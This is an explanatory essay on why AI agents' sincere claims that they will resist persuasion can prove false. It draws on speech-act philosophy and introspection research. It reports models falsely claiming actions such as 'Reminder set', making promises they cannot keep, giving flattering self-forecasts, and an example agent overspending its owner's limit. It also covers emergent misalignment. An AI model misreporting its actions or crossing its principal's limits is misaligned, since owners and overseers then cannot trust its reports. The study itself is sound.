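# Honest but mistaken AI claims about resistance to persuasion

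## What a declared limit on persuadability is and how it can be sincere yet false

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can describe how they would respond to someone trying to change their mind. These descriptions matter most for agents, which act on a person's behalf by sending messages or spending money, because agents deal with people who gain from persuading them. A model may state, without intending to deceive, that no argument would move it past a certain point, and may later be persuaded to go past it.

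Suppose a purchasing agent's owner wants a used printer. The agent tells the owner, and later the seller, that no argument will make it pay more than 500 dollars. It is not bluffing and has no higher figure in reserve. The seller keeps writing, saying that the printer is in better shape than the photographs suggest, that another buyer is interested, and that the agent is being rigid over a trifle. After twenty messages, the agent pays 560 dollars.

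The agent's statement is a declared limit, or self-bound, which is a model's own statement of how far persuasion could move it. Persuadability is how readily a model changes a stated belief, a decision or an action because of what someone says to it. A model yields when persuasion leads it to cross its declared limit, either in words (agreeing that 560 is the right price) or in action (sending the money). Its yield rate is the share of trials of a stated kind in which it yields. A statement is sincere, as the term is used here, if the speaker does not intend to mislead and the statement matches the speaker's own best estimate, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

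### The claim and the rate

A declared limit is a model's claim that it will give in to a certain class of arguments at a rate of at most *b*. The class might be everything a seller could write in twenty messages without threats or forged documents. Testers run the negotiation many times and measure the rate *p* at which the model gives in. The claim is false when *p* exceeds *b*.

The purchasing agent said "no argument", which sets *b* at zero, so one payment of 560 dollars refutes the claim. If it had said it would stay within 500 dollars in nineteen negotiations out of twenty, *b* would be 0.05, and a single payment above that limit would be only weak evidence against the claim. The owner would have to rerun the negotiation many times to test it. If 30 of 200 reruns ended above 500 dollars, *p* would be 0.15, three times what the agent had claimed.

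An agent's average yield rate over a class of arguments can be far below its yield rate for the most effective argument in the class. Suppose the class holds 1,000 arguments, of which 999 never work on the agent and one works nine times in ten. The average yield rate is then 0.0009, and an owner who samples arguments at random will probably conclude that the agent is immovable. A seller who has found the one effective argument will succeed 90 per cent of the time. "I hardly ever give way" is a claim about the average over ordinary arguments, whereas "No argument will move me" is a claim about the most effective one. The second claim is much harder to check, because sampling gives a fair estimate of the average but only a lower bound on the maximum, set by the most effective argument tried so far.

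### A forecast and a resolution

"I won't pay more than 500" can be a prediction about what the speaker will do or a resolution to keep to that limit whatever anyone says. The agent's sentence is both, and philosophers of language have worked out how the two differ.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the detective's list is supposed to match what the man takes, whereas the man is supposed to take what is on the shopping list. If both lists say "bacon" and the man actually took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing "bacon" to "pork chops". The shopper can't correct his that way, because his mistake was in what he bought. Assertions and predictions are like the detective's list and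 express beliefs, while promises and vows are like the shopping list and express intentions.

If the agent's statement was a forecast, it was inaccurate and needs a better number. If it was a resolution, 500 was the right number and the agent's conduct was at fault. Either can fail without the other. Suppose the seller splits the price into 500 for the printer and 60 for "handling", and persuades the agent to treat the fee as a separate matter. The agent may exceed its limit while still trying to keep to it, so the forecast is wrong but the resolution never lapsed. Now suppose the agent gives in and agrees to 560, but the owner's bank declines the payment. The agent has abandoned its resolution, but the forecast about money still comes true.

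The standard account of sincerity in promises comes from Searle (1965). In *What is a Speech Act?*, his sincerity condition for promising to do something is that the speaker intends to do it. Refraining counts as doing, so a promise not to overpay qualifies. Searle adds that intending an act involves thinking it possible. An insincere promise is still a promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention whether or not he has it. The sincerity condition doesn't require the speaker to succeed, so a declared limit can be sincere and still turn out false.

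However, intending to keep a promise may not be enough to make it sincere. In *Lying by Promising*, Marsili (2016) argues that anyone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it, so the sincerity conditions of both acts apply. His example is a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and fully intends to try, but believes he will almost certainly fail. The mechanic is sincere by Searle's condition, but Marsili counts him as a liar and reports that native English speakers agreed when given stories of this type. The purchasing agent also passes Marsili's stricter test if it both aimed at 500 and expected to stay there.

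Whether it should have expected that is a separate question. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) considers a smoker who decides to quit, knowing that most people who quit have tried several times before. Believing he will succeed goes against the evidence, but without that belief his resolution is not serious. Marušić favors belief, provided the resolution is rational, because what we will do is up to us and we need not treat it as something to predict. *The Promising Puzzle*, a later reply, holds that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but adds that our evidence is often better than other people's failures suggest. This dispute concerns the speaker; even on Marušić's account, the smoker's doctor has reason to go by the statistics, and the owner and the seller are in the doctor's position.

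### Four ways a limit can fail

The same outward facts, 500 declared and 560 paid, fit four quite different histories.

The agent may have lied. It may have planned from the start to go to 600 and named 500 to get a better price. In that case, it never had the intention it claimed, and the later payment only revealed this.

Or the agent made a sincere mistake about itself, as in the story above. It intended to stop at 500, and its best estimate was that it would, but it misjudged how twenty messages could affect it. It is debatable what "intended" and "best estimate" refer to in a language model. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, expects that nobody will be able to identify beliefs and intentions inside AI systems for the foreseeable future. It is therefore safest to treat "the purchasing agent meant it" as a claim about conduct,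 namely that nothing in its reasoning or behaviour aimed at misleading anyone, and that it gave the same estimate where a false one would have gained it nothing. How far experiments can establish this is a question for later. Fleig-Goldstein also distinguishes a commitment from a disposition. Someone can hold a commitment and fail to live up to it, if they treat the failure as a fault and try to do better. One payment of 560 therefore does not show that the agent had no commitment to 500.

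An agent may also be wrong about its state at the time of speaking, and never have had the firm intention it reported. Philosophers disagree about whether such a report is insincere. Marušić thinks that a person who wrongly takes himself to believe what he asserts is insincere without knowing it. Marsili would count a speaker as insincere only if he is aware that his words don't match his state of mind. On either view, the agent did not intend to mislead anyone, so the report is not a lie.

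A limit can also fail because the system never had the means to keep it. Suppose the agent had said "I will remember this limit and apply it every time we deal", but it has no memory that lasts between conversations. It could not keep its word, however strong its resolve. In an interview, 3:AM's *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says that promising the impossible is very different from promising the difficult, because what is impossible is not up to us.

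Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often language models make promises of this kind. They define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out the act. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes an empty commitment when it answers "I'll remind you tomorrow". The researchers compiled 293 requests that invite such promises, including requests for reminders, for callbacks, and to remember an allergy for next time. They tested four openly available models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on these requests in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three had the basic tools and one real way to follow up: a scheduler, a lasting memory, or a way to pass work to human staff.

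When models had no tools and no information in the prompt about what the system could do later, 45.9 per cent of replies failed. In 37.2 per cent the model made an empty commitment, and in another 8.7 per cent it falsely claimed to have already done something ("Reminder set"). These figures are probably somewhat high. The AI judge that labelled the replies flagged some that human annotators read as honest refusals or clarifying questions, though the rate is still at least 31.5 per cent if every such disagreement counts against the judge. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and roughly one reply in four failed on the requests they drew from existing collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. The failures seem to occur mainly in small models. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4 per cent of replies, though it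 also served as the judge and so graded itself.

Tang and colleagues detect the failure by comparing the promise with the agent's configuration at the moment it speaks, so they need no record of what happened afterwards. Adding a short factual paragraph to the prompt about what the system could and could not do reduced the failure rate in the setup without tools from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent. Neither method works for the purchasing agent's mistake. The agent could have kept its limit by declining to pay, so a list of its tools would not show that the twentieth message would persuade it. The owner also has no such facts to add to the prompt until someone has run the trials.

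The last possibility is that the agent was right to pay because, somewhere in the twenty messages, the seller proved that the printer comes with a spare drum worth 90 dollars, which the owner would otherwise have had to buy. A justified change of mind is one warranted by good new evidence or a sound argument, and an agent that could never make one would be a poor buyer. The declared limit was still false because the agent had said that *no* argument would move it, so the fault lies in that claim rather than in the payment. Tang and colleagues use a formal definition of a commitment, taken from earlier work on software agents, that includes the party who owes, the party who is owed, the act, and a condition that releases the debtor. With such a condition, the agent could have declared "No more than 500, unless the seller documents something that changes what the printer is worth to my owner",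 and the limit would have remained true when it paid more for the spare drum.

A measure of *p* that counts every crossing of the declared limit includes cases of good judgement as well as weakness. To measure weakness alone, testers need either arguments that contain no good reason to change position or an independent verdict on which reasons were good.

### Why anyone wants such a limit

People ask for declared limits, even though they can go wrong in many ways. The owner wants to know what the agent might cost him. To the seller, the agent's statement is closer to a warning than a promise, because by Searle's conditions a promise is a pledge to do something the hearer wants, and the seller would much prefer a buyer who can go higher. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a buyer would want to issue such a warning. A buyer who can visibly bind himself to a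 maximum will often get the goods at that price, because the seller must either accept it or lose the sale. For this to work, others must have good reason to expect the buyer to keep his commitment. Schelling therefore described the right to be sued as an advantage, since nobody would lend money to someone who lacked it. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes a related example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and live, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he says until the ship is past.

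Ulysses correctly predicted that he would yield and arranged for ropes, whereas the purchasing agent predicted that it would not yield, saw no need for restraints, and gave only its word. Work on bargaining between AI systems can overlook this difference. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. She grants that the self-model may not match what the agent ends up doing, and hopes that the resulting noise will be small. The purchasing agent did well by that definition, because if the owner and the seller had believed everything it said, their model of the agent would have matched its own. They would still have been wrong by 60 dollars.

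The source of the agent's picture of itself therefore matters. Introspection is reporting on one's own states or tendencies through access to them, rather than from general knowledge or by reading one's own output. An agent that says it will stop at 500 because its instructions contain that figure need not be introspecting, since an outsider who has read the same instructions could make the same forecast. Privileged access is a stronger notion. A model has it when it has information about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. If the purchasing agent had privileged access, it should forecast its own yielding better than an observer with the same instructions and the same record of past negotiations. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' forecasts of their own behaviour were largely generic and leaned towards the flattering.

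## Where a model's statements about itself come from

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. When the purchasing agent generates "I would not be persuaded", it may do so for reasons that have little to do with how it behaves under pressure. The sentence could come from general text about AI assistants, self-descriptions the model learned in training, a simulation of the negotiation, or a readout of something inside the network. These sources can mix, and the owner can't tell from the sentence alone which of them produced it.

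### Four routes to "I would not be persuaded"

Books, news stories and forum posts describe many machines that nobody can persuade, and many people who claim the same about themselves. A model trained on such text can give the expected answer to a question about its firmness without using any information about itself. It would then give the same answer about any capable AI system. The generic forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar found across nine evaluations are consistent with this explanation. The answer is accurate if AI systems in general resist persuasion and this model is no exception.

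Generic answers can often be right. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had models of several sizes choose between products, such as washing machines, for fictitious characters and then state how much weight each feature carried. Before any training on the characters' tastes, all but the smallest model described their own choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. A model that picks the quieter washing machine does not need introspection to report that it cares about noise, since almost anyone would guess the same.

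Developers also train assistants on example conversations in which the assistant talks about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o saying "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which is true but probably comes from its training data or prompt. A developer can teach a model to say "I keep to my limits under pressure" in the same way. That claim is accurate if the developer described the model's behaviour correctly and the behaviour hasn't changed since. But the developer may well have written it as an aim, before anyone knew how firm the finished model would be.

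A model might instead work out what it would do. Binder and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The network's earlier layers could arrive at "Fuji" and its later layers could pick out the "u", so the model could answer without writing the word. For the printer, the model would have to simulate the seller's messages and its own replies internally, then report the final price. Its forecast is accurate if the imagined seller argues like the real one and the imagined replies match those the model would give.

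The last possibility is that the network contains a state that makes the model hard to persuade, and that the model's report depends on this state. The report is then accurate if the state is present when the model makes it and still governs the model's behaviour when the twentieth message arrives. Ordinary training gives models no practice at reporting their internal states because, as Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, a model never observes those states while it is learning. For example, many current models send each token through a few of their many specialised sub-networks, called experts, but the training text doesn't record which expert handled the word "cat". A model can learn indirect associations at best, unless someone trains it on the answers, as Geiping went on to do.

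How an agent produces a self-report matters even to an owner who cares only about accuracy, because it affects when the report will be wrong. If a software update makes the agent easier to persuade, a statement learned in training will stay the same, while a readout of the agent's current state will change with the agent. Atkinson and colleagues therefore call a self-report introspection only if it matches the agent's behaviour and was caused by the process it describes.

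### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

Researchers test for privileged access by having a model and an outsider, usually another model, predict the same thing from the same information.

Binder and colleagues recorded how one model, for example Llama 70B, replied to a large set of prompts, such as a list of countries to continue. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about those replies, such as what the second character would be or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same questions and answers about Llama. Both models then predicted Llama's replies on kinds of task that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, and neither could reason in writing before answering.

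Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own behaviour and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

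In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had shifted, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A memorised self-description would have kept matching the old behaviour, so this result favours simulation or readout.

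However, the ability needed training. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 32.6 per cent, only slightly better than always guessing the most common reply, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately an ordinary assistant describes its limits unprompted. Even the fine-tuned models did no better than the guessing baseline on long outputs, where they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their response.

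An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), includes a test much closer to persuasion. A model often changes its answer when a user drops a hint or asks "Are you sure?". The researchers trained Llama 70B to predict when it would do this, and trained GPT-4o to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. Llama's behaviour was therefore fairly predictable, but Llama predicted it no better than GPT-4o did. On this evidence, an owner who wants to know whether an agent will give way can do just as well by asking another model trained on the agent's past behaviour.

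Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubted that even the successful comparisons showed privileged access. Models from different developers differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so each may find its own behaviour easier to learn than the other's and predict it better without introspecting. Reversing the roles, as Binder and colleagues did, rules out a difference in general ability but not this explanation. The comparison should instead use a model almost identical to the one under test.

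Song and colleagues looked for such an effect in 21 openly available models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Anyone with access to the network can measure a model's preference between two sentences by calculating log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂), where *P*(*S*) is the probability the model assigns to sentence *S*. The researchers also asked each model directly which sentence was better English. They then checked whether a model's answers tracked its own probabilities more closely than those of other models, including copies trained from a different random start.

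A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-copies. The match was worse only for unrelated models, and once the researchers controlled for similarity, being the same model made no further difference. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. The models were good at grammar by both methods, but a model's stated judgements agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about sentences may differ from the knowledge it uses to produce them. A purchasing agent could likewise have a sound idea of what a firm buyer does, while a separate set of habits determines what it pays.

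The two studies are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves but did not compare them with near-copies. Song and colleagues made that comparison using models they had not fine-tuned, so a model fine-tuned to predict itself might still do so better than its near-copy.

A model can also appear to introspect when it is only reading its own words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model seemed able to tell its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when later researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. Another model that saw the same text guessed the temperature just as well.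 An agent that has turned down ten offers from a seller and then says "I am not easily moved" may likewise be summarising the conversation, which the seller can also read.

### Newer tests, for and against

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, argue that frontier models have privileged access without any special training. In four tasks, a model had to predict the *k*-th word of its own reply, forecast its choice in an ethical dilemma, work out which of five similar questions had led to a given answer of its own, and guess a secret word from clues written by another instance of itself. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). The clue task contributed little because every model scored above 90 per cent.

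The ethical dilemmas matter most here because the model has to forecast a decision that it reaches only after long reasoning. The researchers had a model reason in writing about a dilemma ten times and averaged the results into a distribution *p* over the two options. They then asked it, without reasoning, to forecast the choice it would make after reasoning, which gave a distribution *p′*, and to answer the dilemma, which gave a "gut" distribution *p\**. They measured how far each was from *p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *q* is *p′* or *p\**. The divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model picks option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning and 50 per cent by gut, and forecasts 70 per cent. The divergence is then 0.19 for the gut answer and only 0.03 for the forecast.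 GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average much closer than its gut answers to the choices it made after reasoning.

There is another possible explanation for this result besides looking inward. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that the forecasting prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text. Transplanting this attention pattern into the gut run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift in the answer. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecast may have improved because the model thought harder about the dilemma, without consulting anything about itself.

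The comparison between models also has a weakness. The researchers picked tasks on which different models give very different answers, and the competing models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from. A model that answered every forecasting question as if it were about itself would therefore do best. That would be a real form of self-knowledge, but it would not show that the model predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider.

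Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take the sceptical side in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's report could not be inferred from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own state, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than merely having that state. In their view, a model that simulates its own reply meets the first condition but not the second.

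Singh and colleagues then reran experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. One of these, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, bears on persuasion because it tests prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by presenting evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the network represented each belief, sorted the results into three groups, and found that models could predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only two names, "France" and "Rome", as the network encodes them before any processing. The classifier was right 50 to 57 per cent of the time, against 42 to 54 per cent for the models. They suggest that it was using something as simple as how common the names are. Without access to the model's later processing, the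 classifier thus predicted the strength of the model's belief against contrary evidence at least as well as the model did.

How much Singh and colleagues' second condition matters depends on the purpose of the inquiry. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity in the network passes a threshold. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text.) The rule fails the condition because it represents nothing about itself. Yet an agent with a similar alarm for "I am about to overpay" would still be useful to its owner. For judging a declared limit, only privileged access and the accuracy of the report matter.

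When a model declares a limit, it also resolves to keep it, which takes some self-control. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal states. They had a model write the same sentence fifty times and, after each, gave it a score calculated from its activations. The model's task was to raise the score, which it could do only by changing its internal state because the text was fixed. Across four models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent. Keeping to a price takes far less control than this, since an agent can reread its limit in the conversation. But the result doesn't support the idea that a model can hold an inner attitude steady by deciding to.

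### Concept injection

A model's answers to questions about its inner states are hard to check because nobody knows the right answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known state into the network.

He first recorded a model's activations as it read a passage with a certain feature, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials he added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question, and in others he added nothing. The visible text was the same in both, so someone who read only the conversation could not have told which trials included the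 vector.

When the injected concept was capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it noticed an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. When the concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20 per cent of the time. They were the most capable models in the study, so newer ones may do better. Lindsey warns that models still usually fail and may invent the further details they offer, such as how intense the thought felt.

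Suppose an experimenter injects a concept into a model in half of all trials, and the model notices one injection in five and never raises a false alarm. Its report of noticing something is then much stronger evidence than its report of noticing nothing. The first is always correct, while the second lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent. "I would not be persuaded" is like a report of noticing nothing, because the model is saying that it finds no weakness in itself.

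In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). They scored separately whether a model noticed an injection and whether it named the right concept. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen3-235B noticed an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7 per cent for noticing and 12.9 per cent for naming. Neither model reported a thought in the control trials.

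When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. The models' wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concept, as they should have if the models had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's earlier "Ok" in the conversation with the concept word itself. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while its rate of noticing rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. Naming also dropped sharply when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but name the concept by other means, mostly because the injection makes them more likely to write the word.

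Even the evidence that models notice injected thoughts is weaker than it sounds. At many injection layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. At one setting where this didn't happen, Qwen still claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts, and could not reliably tell the two cases apart when given the option.

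Concept injection shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state by a path that does not run through the visible text. But persuadability is a poor candidate for this kind of detection. An injected concept is an anomaly in the activations while the model answers. When the purchasing agent declares its limit, the seller has not yet written anything, and there may be nothing unusual happening inside an agent that would pay 560 dollars after twenty messages, because being easily persuaded is part of how it normally works. An agent might have a better chance of noticing pressure during the negotiation, since the prompts about an obsession registered as odd. But those prompts were blatant, and a seller's remark that another buyer is interested is much less obvious.

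### Tendencies that training instils

Persuadability is a standing tendency, and models can sometimes describe their own tendencies without having been told about them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky options or writing insecure code, without any text describing the behaviour. The models could then describe it themselves, and Song and colleagues give "The code I write is insecure" as an example.

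Naphade and colleagues offer a simple account of how self-description could arise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to certain questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. The link between a prompt and a reply had carried over to questions about that reply. If this is how self-description usually arises, training that reinforces yielding to persuasion may also lead a model to say that it yields, without the model inspecting anything.

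Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such self-descriptions change to match a model's behaviour when that behaviour changes twice. Training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions, or on insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 in this way, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves.

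Across all 15 versions, the self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). But during the repair stage, the self-ratings of the models trained on trivia fell much more than their harmfulness did. Their average harmfulness went from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings went from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models, since the largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18.

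Part of this gap may arise because the researchers scored harm by the worst of ten replies to each prompt, whereas a self-rating presumably reflects typical behaviour. But the worst case still matters to an owner who worries that a single argument might work. The researchers also note that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspective reasoning. Either way, retraining an easily persuaded agent to be firmer could improve its self-description more than its conduct.

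A model can also acquire a tendency well before it can describe it. Atkinson and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on five product features. The weights were random, so the model could not infer them from common sense. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for descriptions, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose almost as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

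The researchers traced the change to where the network stored the preferences. In the later version, the preferences sat five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them. An agent could therefore have a firm habit of giving way to persistent sellers and still be unable to report it, because the habit is stored where those parts cannot use it.

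### One reply and a rate over many conversations

Most successes in these experiments concern something short, such as a letter, a word or a choice between two options. A network computes each token in a single run from input to output, called a forward pass. When a question is about a one-word reply, the model can compute that reply while it answers the question. A negotiation of twenty messages takes thousands of forward passes, and the seller writes half the text.

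To calculate the yield rate *p*, one could in principle list every conversation *c* in which the agent crosses its limit, work out the probability *P*(*c*) of each, and add them up:

*p* = Σ *P*(*c*)

Each *P*(*c*) is a product over all the steps of the chance that the seller writes a certain message times the chance that the agent answers it in a certain way. The agent's network determines the agent's answers but not the seller's messages. No single run of the model represents *p*. This suggests the hypothesis that a model could have privileged access to its next reply but none to its yield rate.

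An agent can accurately simulate its most likely reply to each message and still be wrong about whether it will be persuaded over a whole conversation. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of giving in at each of twenty messages, whatever happened before. Its most likely reply to any one message is a refusal, so an agent that simulated each reply would predict a refusal every time and might conclude, "I would not be persuaded." But its chance of refusing all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so it would give in during about 64 per cent of negotiations.

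The failures with film reviews and stories fit this hypothesis, and Binder and colleagues suggest that a single run is too short to simulate a long reply. But several findings count against it. A single run can carry information about probabilities as well as the most likely reply. Binder and colleagues trained their models only on the most likely reply, then compared the models' predictions with how often each reply appeared over repeated sampling. For Llama, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 after it. The gap was 21.3 points for a different model trained to predict Llama's replies. An agent like this might predict the 5 per cent correctly, but it would still have to compound that figure over twenty messages and over sellers it has not encountered before.

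The dilemma forecasts of Naphade and colleagues are harder to fit into this account. A model needs a great many runs to reach a decision by reasoning in writing, yet GPT-5.2 could partly predict how such decisions would come out on average without going through those runs. However, nobody was arguing with the model, and it had only two options.

The most serious difficulty is that a model may not need to compute its yield rate if training has left a summary of it in the weights. Atkinson and colleagues studied characters' preferences that could be recovered only from many choices, yet the large model came to state them quite accurately. A model that has gone through enough negotiations in training might similarly learn that it tends to give way to persistent sellers. However, the preferences were fixed weights on five features, whereas yielding depends on an opponent who adapts. The grammar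 results of Song and colleagues raise a different doubt, which is that the length of the conversation may not be what matters. Models showed no privileged access even to the probability of a short sentence, which is about as close to a model's ordinary computation as anything could be.

A direct test would keep the agent and the seller fixed and vary the length of the negotiation between one, five and twenty messages. At each length, the agent and an outsider with the same record of past negotiations would both forecast the yield rate. If the hypothesis is right, any advantage the agent has at one message should shrink as the negotiation gets longer. If the weights hold a summary that only the agent can use, the advantage should remain at twenty messages.

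## How persuasion moves a model and how yielding is measured

Testers measure yielding by recording an agent's position, trying to persuade it, and recording its position again. They repeat this many times and compare the results with a control, a set of similar conversations without the persuasion. In the earlier example, 30 of the purchasing agent's 200 negotiations, or 15 per cent, ended above 500 dollars. Suppose testers run another 200 in which the seller writes just as often but only repeats the asking price, and the agent overpays in 8 of them, or 4 per cent. The seller's arguments then account for about 11 percentage points, or about 22 of the 30 overpayments, though all 30 cost the owner money.

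Persuasion experiments need controls because models often change their answers for other reasons. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to take sides on contested topics such as climate geoengineering, argued for the opposite side, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. gpt-4.1-nano switched sides and stayed there in 69 per cent of trials when the argument appealed to authority, but also in 52 per cent of trials without any persuasion tactic. Llama 3.1 8B switched more often without a tactic (87 per cent) than with any of the five tested (66 to 81 per cent). Without the control, the researchers might have concluded that these tactics worked very well on Llama, when something else in the procedure was changing its answers.

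Testers may record a model's position as a belief it states, a decision it makes, or an action it takes with a tool. A model can resist persuasion on one of these and yield on another.

### Stated beliefs

Beliefs are the easiest to measure because testers only have to ask. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for a claim to a second model, which rated its own agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) before, during and after the conversation. They tested 961 contested claims about politics, ethics and society, and 817 false answers to factual questions. The persuading model had either one attempt or up to four.

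The researchers scored each conversation by how much of the possible change took place. If agreement rose from *s*₀ to *s*ₜ, the score is (*s*ₜ − *s*₀)/(5 − *s*₀). If it fell, they divided by *s*₀ − 1 instead, which gives a negative score. A model that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, and one that moves from 4 to 5 scores 1. The model's susceptibility is its average score over many conversations. This is not a yield rate, because the models declared no limit to cross. A higher score also doesn't mean that a model changed sides, since the move from 2 to 4 goes from disagreement to agreement but scores lower than the move from 4 to 5, which only strengthens agreement.

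Models generally became more susceptible when the persuader had more attempts, though the first two attempts usually had the most effect. GPT-4o resisted a single argument on a contested claim better than most of the other models, but over several turns it yielded more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On false claims, both were over 50 per cent more resistant than the next best model. The ranking changed with the topic and the number of turns, which matters more than the ranking itself because these models are now old.

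Self-reported agreement is useful only if it is stable and accurate. When Bozdag and colleagues repeatedly asked five models for their initial views, four gave nearly the same rating each time. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, was less consistent, and its recorded starting score matched its most common answer only 16 per cent of the time. Human readers of 125 conversations put the model on the same side of the claim as its own rating in 76 per cent of their judgements. In most settings, the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about the claim matched their ratings more than 90 per cent of the time.

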